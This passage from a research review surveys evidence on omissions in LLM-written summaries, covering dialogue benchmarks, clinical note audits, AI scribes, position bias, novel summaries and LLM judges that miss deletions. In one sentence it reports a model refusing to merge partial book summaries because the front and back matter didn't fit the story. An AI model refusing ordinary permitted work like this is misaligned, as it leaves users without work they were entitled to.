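| Qwen3-14B | +4.8 | +4.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.9 | +4.7 | −0.3 |

These gains are about half the size of R1's lead over V3, but they are larger on long conversations. For example, GLM-4.6's coverage of meetings rose from 38.3 to 51.0 with reasoning on.

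More reasoning doesn't always improve summaries. GPT-5-nano used the most reasoning tokens of any model but scored well below GPT-5-mini on all three measures. Some models also used more reasoning where less was needed. GLM-4.6, for example, reasoned for longer about simple conversations than about complicated ones.

### An instruction with no reader and no length

The models' only instruction, apart from a required output format, was "Summarize the above conversation". It didn't specify the summary's readers, purpose or length.

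That makes the focus scores hard to interpret. Gemini also listed the key facts without a specified reader, so focus here measures how closely two models' general judgments of importance match. Focus also depends on how much a model writes by default. In the tests of score ranking described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's focus was much higher when the request favored focus than when it favored coverage. A model may therefore score low in OmniCSEval only because it wasn't asked to be selective.

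The matching rule adds to the effect of length. The judge matches each key fact to the one sentence that best supports it. One benefit is that repetition lowers focus, which it doesn't in FineSurE. If Summary 1 in the meeting example stated the budget cut twice, its focus would be 3/4. But the number of matched sentences can't exceed the number of key facts. The meetings average 19.5 key facts, so a 30-sentence summary of a typical one could have a focus of at most 65%, even if every sentence were useful.

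As with FineSurE, counting by sentence can make the focus score too generous. To measure faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues split the summaries into about 1.1 million facts, or roughly 22 per summary. A summary with average coverage conveys about nine key facts, so focus would be around 40% if counted by fact, compared with 79% by sentence. The 40% is very rough, because one model split the summaries and another wrote the key facts, possibly in larger pieces. Still, over-inclusion may be much more common than the published scores indicate.

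### Why clinical omission rates differ so much

Published omission rates for medical summaries range from about 3% to over 60%. Much of that range comes from what each study counted.

The 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations cited earlier for AI-written chart summaries are counts of physicians' comments. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians try a tool that summarizes the notes in a patient's record. The physicians could type comments on each summary, and did so for 147 of the 208. Two reviewers sorted the comments by topic and found 46 about missing information.

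The physicians wrote down what they happened to notice, and missing facts are easy to overlook, so dividing 46 by 147 doesn't give an omission rate. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary combined. Another 27 comments were about technical limits like this, such as a summary that could draw on only two notes.

The same comments are some of the only clinical evidence on over-inclusion. Seventeen were complaints about irrelevant information and six were about excessive length. One physician objected that a summary for a colonoscopy patient listed bunions and chicken pox.

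Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits. It reduced a typical note from about 800 words to 235. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note, section by section, and found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant, most often a finding from the physical examination.

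The 47% counts every summary with at least one omission, regardless of how many it had or how serious they were. A senior physician rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and the omissions averaged 0.67. Two scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm. In one of those cases, the summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes. GPT-3.5's summaries were more than one and a half times as long as GPT-4's, but 50% of them still had omissions.

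Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report an omission rate of only 3.45%. This is a share of the sentences in the transcript, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, point out. It looks tiny next to 47%, but the two numbers could describe equally good summarizers. If every source sentence has a 3.45% chance of being an omission, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of *n* sentences has at least one is:

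$$1 - (1 - 0.0345)^n$$

That comes to 47% for a source of 18 sentences and 97% for a source of 100. Real omissions probably cluster in the worst summaries, which would lower both figures, but most summaries can still have omissions even when the rate per sentence is small.

The task matters as well. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used one summarizer, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of medical text. GPT-5 then labeled each source sentence by whether it was important and whether the summary covered it. The compression ratio in this table is the length of the source divided by the length of the summary:

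| Source | Sentences in source | Compression ratio | Omission rate per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 43.5% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

With the same model and the same labeling method, the omission rate varied more than sixfold, while the hallucination rate stayed between 4.4% and 8.5%. Omissions increase when a summary has to be much shorter than its source, but hallucinations depend much less on compression.

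The 61% figure also implies a very broad standard of importance, since it means that about 219 of the 359 sentences in a typical record were important but missing from a summary of about 36 sentences. Medical notes repeat information, and one summary sentence can convey several from the source, but probably no summary of that length could meet a standard under which most of the record belongs in it.

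Reviewers also find more omissions when they have a list of possible ones to check. Lin and colleagues gave two clinicians up to ten possible omissions, found by their detector, for each of 25 hospital-course summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. Kahl and colleagues' physicians had no such list, and their written reviews mentioned missing information about once for every three summaries. The two studies used different summaries and models, but unaided readers probably miss many omissions.

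### Three AI scribes under strict and lenient review

The most careful recent audit examined AI scribes, which draft a clinician's note from the conversation with a patient. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 notes. They wrote 40 of the consultations themselves and took the rest from recordings in the two public collections covered by their audit of reference notes.

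Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times for candidate errors and rated 5,898 candidates as important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, with instructions to reject it for any defensible reason. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

That figure covers failures of every kind. Some, such as invented names and dates, might not occur in a clinic where the scribe can access the patient's record, and the figure is 24.8% without those two kinds. Two of the products worked from replayed audio, so some failures may have begun as speech-recognition errors. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified failures and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the resulting advice but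 no diagnosis.

Clinicians mostly agreed with the failures that passed the strict review. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 sampled failures, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But both also assessed some important candidates that the models had rejected, without being told which they were, and judged all 13 to be real failures, so the strict review evidently excluded many genuine errors.

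To see how much the standard mattered, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and reviewed their 1,295 candidates again. The lenient instruction asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor:

| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
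| Both, with a third model to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A single change to the reviewer's instruction raised the share of notes counted as faulty from about a quarter to nearly all. Neither figure is the true rate, because no agreed standard defines how serious a problem must be to count. A hospital comparing two products should therefore be suspicious of any difference in failure rates unless the same reviewer applied the same instruction to both.

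Strict review rejects omissions especially often. The models upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about a wrong dose or measurement, but only 6.1% of those about a missing fact. A wrong dose is easy to confirm, but a reviewer can nearly always find a defensible reason to say that a missing fact didn't belong in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, another model pass attributed 26 rejections to the fact being unimportant or not required in that kind of note, and 10 to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note.

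This helps explain why omissions are 23.1% of the failures here but 54% to 86% of the errors in the earlier human-reviewed audits that Fox and colleagues cite. The gap is much smaller for the share of notes with an omission, which was 18% in a pilot where physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and 15.4% in this audit.

### Do people omit less?

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) asked annotators to compare human summaries with those by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks, including summarizing news and computer code. The annotators preferred the models' summaries on every task. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary.

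The annotators gave only an overall preference, so the result gives little information about omissions. The human-written summaries were also poor in places. Those covering several news articles at once contained 62 hallucinated sentences, compared with 5 in GPT-4's.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion with much stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The summarized texts were Chinese fiction, science news, groups of news articles, academic talks and European Union law. Three annotators ranked each set of six summaries without knowing who had written them, and placed the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time.

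The raters also scored separate qualities out of 5. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness, the quality closest to coverage, and on faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, so length doesn't explain their higher informativeness scores. The human lead grew when the researchers commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training.

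Models haven't become worse at summarizing since 2023. The paper suggests that a single overall verdict rewards fluent writing, which can hide missing content. The two studies also used different texts and human writers. Nobody in the 2026 study checked the summaries against a list of key facts, so a lead of a few tenths of a point can't be converted into a number of omissions.

The study didn't include conversations or clinical notes, where the evidence is mixed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, the AI's summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. The human summaries in OmniCSEval scored below the weakest models, with 39.1% coverage and 65.4% focus.

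Much of that poor coverage is due to short summaries. The human summaries of meetings average between three and six sentences, too few to cover 19.5 key facts, and their coverage was 15.1%. In healthcare, the human summaries are full clinical notes, often hundreds of words long. Their coverage was 81.8%, higher than that of all but three of the 28 models, though their focus was lower than that of every model.

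## Which parts of a source get lost and which get kept

Suppose the condition on the June launch came up halfway through the meeting, and a summary leaves it out. The model may have omitted it because of its position, or because models tend to keep decisions and drop the conditions attached to them. One summary isn't enough to tell which. But if the model reliably includes the condition once someone moves it to the start of the record, its position made the difference.

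Some researchers compare a summary with different parts of its source, which can show only that a passage's position correlates with whether it appears in the summary. To test whether position is the cause, others reorder the source and summarize it again.

### Comparing a summary with each third of its source

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They split each source into a beginning, middle and end, and used embeddings to measure each summary's similarity to each part. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end.

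A summary counted as biased toward the beginning of its source if it was more similar to the beginning than to the middle by over 0.05. Between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries met this test, depending on the model and the type of text. The score doesn't count summaries that lean toward the middle by the same margin, so some of these cases may be chance variation.

Even if the models do favor the beginning of a source, that isn't necessarily an error. Interviewers often introduce the topic first, and reviewers often start with their verdict, so a good summary might resemble the opening more than the rest. The models were also small or old (GPT-3.5 and three models with at most 8 billion parameters).

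### Changing the order

For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article in each set supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Every article appeared first, second and third, so any consistent difference between positions in the input must come from the order.

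The summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, with a BERTScore 0.021 to 0.038 higher than for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in these scores. It had no significant effect on word overlap or factual consistency. This is causal evidence of a small bias toward the first article in one model. Similarity scores don't identify key facts, so they can't show whether any were lost.

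A larger test found that the order of the source articles had no significant effect on the quality of summaries or on their political fairness. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarize groups of articles about the same political event, in four different orders. Averages over several articles can hide a shift from one article to another, but a strong preference for the first article would probably have changed the political balance.

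Newer models still show position effects, though not always in the same direction. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, gave nine models two or four short videos at once and asked for a summary of each. They rotated the videos so that each appeared once in every position. With pairs of household videos under a minute long, GPT-5.4 favored the first video and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second. The scores imply that each model's coverage of the less favored video was roughly 25% to 30% lower.

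With four household videos, both preferences nearly disappeared. Across all nine models, coverage of the two middle videos was between about 5 percentage points lower and 3 points higher than coverage of the first and last. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, so some of the larger differences may be noise. Results for text may also differ from those for video.

Position can also affect accuracy. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found that summaries were less faithful when the most important documents were in the middle of the input. This evidence is also causal, but it concerns faithfulness, not coverage.

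### Legal conclusions and the reasons for them

Facts also play different roles in an argument. *ARC* measures coverage separately for each role in 1,049 legal opinions and 40 computer graphics papers. The roles in the opinions are the issue before the court, the reasons for the decision and the conclusion. In the papers, they are the paper's own claims, background claims and data.

GPT-4o splits each important argument into atomic facts, and a judge model marks each fact as covered, missing or misrepresented. If *R* is the set of important arguments and *F*ᵣ is the set of facts in argument *r*, then:

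$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\text{facts in } F_r \text{ that the summary covers}}{|F_r|}$$

In one case, a court upheld a warrant to search a house for weapons used in an attempted armed robbery. The summary mentioned the warrant but not the weapons or the robbery, so it scored 1/3 on the issue. It scored 1/3 on the reason and 1/1 on the conclusion, for an average of 0.56.

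The study tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a sample of 100 legal opinions, their summaries omitted 36% to 56% of the important facts and misrepresented only 2% to 5%. Every model covered conclusions best. Averaging the published figures for the eight models gives these coverage scores:

| Arguments compared | Conclusions | Reasons | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 57% | 56% |
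| Mostly near the start or end of the opinion | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Of similar length | 58% | 48% | 52% |

Much of the advantage of conclusions seems to come from being short. Among arguments of similar length, that advantage falls from about 15 points to between 6 and 9. A short ruling such as "warrant upheld" is easier to convey in full than a long chain of reasons.

Position is harder to rule out, because conclusions mostly come at the end of a legal opinion and issues near the beginning. The second row of the table leaves out opinions with many arguments in the middle, but it doesn't separate the beginning from the end, so a model that kept more from the end of its input would still appear to favor conclusions.

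The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the legal opinions, while the human summaries did not. Model summaries tended to score lower when an opinion's important arguments came later, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.37, not all of them statistically significant. Even the strongest would explain only about 14% of the variation. For the scientific papers, the correlations were mostly close to zero, and the human summaries drew on much the same parts as the models did.

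For the scientific papers, *ARC* reports that models neglect background claims, but this result depends on adjusting for how often each role occurs. Without the adjustment, coverage was roughly 73% for both background claims and the papers' own claims, and 85% for data. All these comparisons between roles are correlations, because nobody changed an argument's role while keeping its content and position the same.

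### What summaries of books leave out

A summary of a novel has to leave out nearly everything. For *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), five models summarized 26 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens in about 600 tokens each. The models summarized a book in chunks if it was too long to process at once, then merged the partial summaries. Fourteen people who had already read the books commented on the results. This table lists how often they complained that important information was missing:

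| Model | Tokens per chunk | Summaries with omissions noted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 65.4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.6% |

Readers complained most often about missing events, which affected between a third and two thirds of summaries, depending on the model. They also found significant details missing from 17% to 38% of summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out crucial characters in 23% of their summaries. These figures are probably too low, because readers wrote general comments and didn't try to list every omission.

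At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about five and two summaries) focused on the ending at the expense of the beginning. Both models often received a whole book at once, so Kim and colleagues suspect a problem with long inputs. But they didn't test this by reordering the books, and the focus on endings could also reflect that endings often matter more than beginnings in a novel.

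Author biographies, dedications and other back matter also affected the summaries. Some summaries confused characters with people named in that material, and others contained entirely invented stories. Kim and colleagues describe Claude 3 Opus as seemingly unaffected, but it refused to merge the partial summaries of two books because the front and back matter didn't fit the story.

These models are now far out of date, but later work found some of the same weaknesses. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave models 16 complete novels and asked 814 questions, each based on a particular passage. GPT-4o listed the key facts in each passage at three levels of detail. The ranges below cover six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

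| Level of detail | Coverage, questions about meaning | Coverage, questions about plot |
|---|---|---|
| Central themes | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting points | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Specific details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

Some loss of detail is expected in a short answer. More worryingly, coverage of details was up to 10 points lower for passages from the middle of a book than for those near either end. Larger models covered more overall but showed a similar drop in the middle. This is also a correlation, but each answer was compared with the facts in its own passage, so it is less likely that the drop occurred because the middle of the book had less to include.

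A reasoning model in the study scored 7 points lower on coverage than a similar model without reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for conversations. Finding one passage in a novel may depend more on retrieving the right text than on judging importance, but the study compared only one pair of models.

For some classics, language models wrote more complete summaries from memory than from the full text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 famous books both ways. Judge models usually rated the summaries from the full text more complete. But they often rated the summaries from memory more complete for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, and did the same for Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. In those cases, the summary from the full text left out parts of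 the story that the model could produce from memory.

### Summaries of topics the source never mentions

If someone asks what a meeting decided about hiring and hiring never came up, the summary should say so. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested whether models do this. They gave five models groups of news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of a related topic that the documents didn't discuss. They told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

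GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B performed best, but did so for about 29% of the news requests. Models generally did worse as the number of documents increased from two to ten. These models are old, and newer ones may have much lower rates.

When the documents did contain something on the topic, models often added material that didn't belong. Belem and colleagues report that up to 75% of the content in summaries was "hallucinated", but that figure includes any point that doesn't match their list of relevant facts. They examined more than 700 points by hand and found that most errors were generic, repetitive or off topic, so much of what they call hallucination is over-inclusion. In the news summaries, outright fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors.

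Summaries were often padded with broad introductory remarks, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to add one or two "takeaways" at the end. Points further down the list were less likely to be relevant. Keeping only the first five points improved the balance of coverage and focus, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

### Why models select badly

Four explanations could account for these patterns, and more than one may be right.

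**Attention over long inputs.** A language model uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each token draws on the others. In most chatbots, a token can draw only on those before it, so the earliest tokens are available to every later one. Zarei and colleagues cite research linking this design to a bias toward early positions. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews evidence that tokens at both ends of an input receive extra attention regardless of relevance. The first few tokens can receive a lot of attention even when they mean very little.

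This would explain why facts in the middle get lost. The reordering experiments support part of the explanation, since they show that position alone can change a summary. But they don't measure attention, and a fixed bias toward one end can't explain why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored opposite positions. Xu and colleagues say their tests don't establish a full causal mechanism. Telling models to give each video equal attention didn't reliably help, and in one case it evened out coverage partly by making the better summaries worse.

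Models learn from text that often puts important information in a predictable place, such as the first paragraph of a news story. They may also learn to give a summary an introduction, a result and a takeaway, even when the source offers little to put in them. These habits would fit the strong coverage of legal conclusions and the generic remarks in Belem and colleagues' summaries, but both findings are only correlations.

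Experiments that change the training provide better evidence. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models extracted too little evidence from the middle of documents, although the reference summaries in most of the collections drew evenly on the whole text. Extra training on documents in their normal order helped the models extract more evidence but barely reduced this bias against the middle. Training on shuffled documents could reduce it, but made the evidence and citations somewhat worse. Training can therefore change the bias, though this doesn't prove that earlier training created it.

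A model's tendency to keep some parts of a source and omit others may be hard to override with a prompt. When *ARC* prompted four models to focus on the key arguments, coverage of legal opinions rose slightly for two of them and fell for the other two. Coverage of scientific papers fell for all four.

Models trained on the verdicts of judges that prefer longer summaries could learn to pad their summaries. This is plausible because training on different scores shifted the balance between coverage and focus in Song and colleagues' experiments. A direct test would train the same model with and without a reward that favors length, then compare the focus of the two versions' summaries.

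Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between a summary's length and its coverage (−0.07 overall). In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, raising the requested length from two sentences per video to six widened the coverage gap between the middle videos and the others from 2.3 to 4.2 points. Longer summaries may therefore leave the same gaps. This is the nearest evidence on why models write too much, but neither result shows the reason.

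When a model summarizes a source in chunks and then merges the summaries, it may drop a detail from chapter 2 because nothing in that chunk shows that the detail matters in chapter 30. The detail is then missing at the merging step, when its importance would be clear. Each further round of merging can lose more. If every round kept 80% of the key facts, two rounds would keep 64%.

The evidence that this happens is indirect. Wan and colleagues found that merging partial summaries or updating one summary chunk by chunk made the final summary less faithful, but they did not measure coverage. In *FABLES*, GPT-4 worked with tiny chunks and received fewer complaints about omissions than GPT-4 Turbo, whose chunks were almost 50 times as large. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of chunk size.

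Splitting the work into parts can also help. Alessa and colleagues found that summarizing each third of a source separately, with a similar word limit for each, was one of the better ways to reduce the bias toward the beginning. When Xu and colleagues asked one model for one video's summary at a time, coverage of the weakest position rose by 2.9 points when there were four videos but fell by 4.1 points when there were two.

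## Why language-model judges overlook omissions

LLM judges are good at noticing what a summary has added or changed, but much worse at noticing what it lacks.

### Finding deleted lines

Language models miss omissions even in a task far simpler than judging a summary. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models two copies of a text, the second with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. A short program that compares the copies line by line would get a perfect score. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, and the two copies together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

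The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. It did well on numbers (95.4) and poems (87.3) but badly on code (30.9), where no model scored above 40.

The models found inserted lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues added lines from *Harry Potter*, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. When they deleted lines instead, the same models scored 30 to 74 on poems and 29 to 36 on code. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sentence from *Harry Potter* stands out in a block of code even to someone who hasn't seen the original.

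*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with AbsenceBench, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was also fairer, because the inserted lines resembled the surrounding text. All three models still found nearly all the lines inserted in code, but their detection of lines deleted from contracts, code and math problems remained "far from ceiling". Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 find deletions in contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini. Stray spaces inside words, which are common in scanned documents, made all three models perform worse, and a moderate number of them did more damage than a space between every letter.

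These models date from late 2025, and today's best models may do better. Fu and colleagues caution that even a perfect score on their test wouldn't show that a model can spot omissions in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a copy that differs from the original only by deletions.

### A gap has nothing to attend to

Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook omissions because of how attention works. Attention compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no keys in the edited copy, so no position there corresponds to the gap.

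To test this, they put a marker in the edited copy wherever a line had been. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | No marker | The words "missing line" | A row of underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |

The improvement with markers is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody measured attention directly. Markers also show where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier whatever the mechanism.

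The deleted line is still in the original, so a model could check the edited copy for each original line in turn. Reasoning models may do something like this, since they often wrote several times as many tokens as the document contained. For the two models that Fu and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning improved scores by an average of only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task.

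Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. They may therefore struggle with summaries like Summary 1 in the meeting example, which omits only one condition.

### Pairs of notes that differ by one error

Judging a summary is harder than the AbsenceBench task because the summary rewords its source and most of what it leaves out should be left out. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes to test judges under these conditions. One note in each pair has been checked against a list of facts from the consultation, and the other is the same note with one error. In 298 pairs the error is a missing fact, and in the other 202 it is an added or altered fact. The main results exclude five of the omission pairs because an earlier experiment had used those consultations to develop a prompt.

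The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They designed the method they recommend, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that their method does better. They have published the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, and one of the judges that did badly is from Composo's own product.

They tested eight simple judges, which cover every combination of three choices: whether the prompt asks only about faithfulness or also about missing information, whether the answer is yes/no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the judge answers once or eight times. Each judge assessed the notes separately. This table shows how often it rated the flawed note in a pair lower, with ties counting as half, so 50% is chance:

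| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 90% | 51% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 91% | 55% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 94% | 58% |
| Faithfulness and omissions | Yes/no | 1 | 79% | 54% |
| Faithfulness and omissions | Yes/no | 8 | 87% | 59% |
| Faithfulness and omissions | Score | 1 | 90% | 59% |
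| Faithfulness and omissions | Score | 8 | 94% | 63% |

The first four judges were not instructed to look for omissions, so their low scores in the last column are unsurprising. The other four were, but still scored only 54% to 63%.

The judge scored near 50% mostly because it gave both notes the same rating, rather than because it was guessing. When asked once for a score covering omissions, it rated the flawed note lower in 27% of pairs, tied the two in 63%, and rated the flawed note higher in 10%.

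Fox and colleagues ran all eight judges on the same GPT model with reasoning turned off, to reflect typical budgets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the same prompt and a single score, but it still ordered only 68% of the omission pairs correctly, compared with 96% for the other errors. The gap between omissions and other errors therefore isn't limited to one model.

Fox and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found a similar gap. Models reviewing lists with planted errors caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Fox and colleagues also cite one opposite result, from a study of mental-health chatbots that used a different task and measure.

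### Ordering a pair and flagging a single note

In practice, a judge gets one note, with no perfect version to compare it with. This is harder than ordering a pair because one cutoff has to work for every note. Suppose a judge gives three complete notes scores of 9, 8 and 7, and gives their flawed versions 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5. It orders every pair correctly. But a cutoff that flags all three flawed notes also flags two of the complete ones, and a cutoff that flags no complete notes catches only one flawed note.

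A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of complete notes that the judge flags. The two yes/no judges with an instruction about omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete notes. The best scoring judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues treat a false-alarm rate above 10% as unusable, and none of the eight judges was clearly better than chance below that limit.

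Changing the prompt helped only a little. The prompt for one version of Composo's own judge included a line that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% throughout. The apparent improvements from an automatic prompt optimizer disappeared on consultations it hadn't used.

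The single-note results depend more on the model. With one plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of the notes with a missing fact and only 2.1% of the complete ones. Its reasoning couldn't be turned off completely, so the improvement may come from the model, the reasoning or both.

### From one open question to many closed ones

To give the judge something to check, Fox and colleagues replace "Is anything missing?" with questions about specific facts:

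1. **List the facts.** A model extracts the important facts from the transcript, about 39 per consultation. It doesn't have the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. **Check and grade them.** Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance.
3. **Look for each fact.** A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. A further check reviews the facts it calls absent.
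4. **Decide.** The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the meeting record, step 1 would list "The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes". Step 3 would then check whether Summary 1 contains this condition, so the judge would only have to look for it without having to identify it first.

The rule about critical facts in the last step caught more omissions than flagging notes with low coverage did. In a test on 47 consultations, using the same verdicts and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cutoff on coverage caught 7.6%. One missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three points, so complete and flawed notes score similarly. Their average coverage was 95.3% and 92.9%, respectively.

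The second method lists and checks the facts in one call. An early run of the prompt optimizer had produced a prompt that tells the judge to list the facts first, but without reasoning the judge had nowhere to write the list. With reasoning on, the judge gave most of the complete notes 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged a note when at least two of three runs scored it lower.

This table compares the methods on the full set. The last column is a calculation that assumes 15% of notes have an omission, close to the share in Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes:

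| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 19% |
| Score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 62% |
| Single call that lists facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 51% |

Both new methods are a large improvement, but they still miss most omissions. They do better on critical facts, where the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single call 58.9%. The pipeline costs about $0.45 a note, ten times as much as the single call, but it identifies the missing fact. The single call returns only a score, so someone has to reread the note to find what was left out.

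The pipeline is also poor at detecting added or altered facts. It correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs that tested for them, because an invented fact doesn't remove any fact on the list. It therefore needs a separate check for faithfulness.

### How much the list helps

More thinking time could explain some of the gains. Fox and colleagues tested this by adding reasoning and the list of facts separately, and measuring how often the judge ordered omission pairs correctly:

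| What the judge does | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one score | 57% | 67% |
| Gives one score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 63% | 70% |
| Gives a verdict on each listed fact | 79% | not tested |

A list of facts helps a judge catch what a summary leaves out a little, but it helps much more when the judge has to give an answer for each fact. This is the best evidence that the form of the question affects how well judges notice omissions.

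The evidence is weaker for the single call. With reasoning on, it ordered 67% of pairs correctly, the same as the plain prompt. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt with reasoning on could flag single notes equally well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that it might. When they flagged every note that Gemini scored below a perfect 10, the plain prompt caught 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. Stronger models may therefore need less help from a special prompt.

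The benchmark could also favor the pipeline. Fox and colleagues created the omissions by removing facts that a model had listed from the transcript, and the pipeline starts by making a similar list. They note that a simpler method with entirely different prompts ordered pairs about as well, but that method also lists facts first, so it could have the same advantage. In another check, a physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best plain judge disagreed. The physician was the study's lead author but didn't know which method had produced each verdict.

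### Results on real notes

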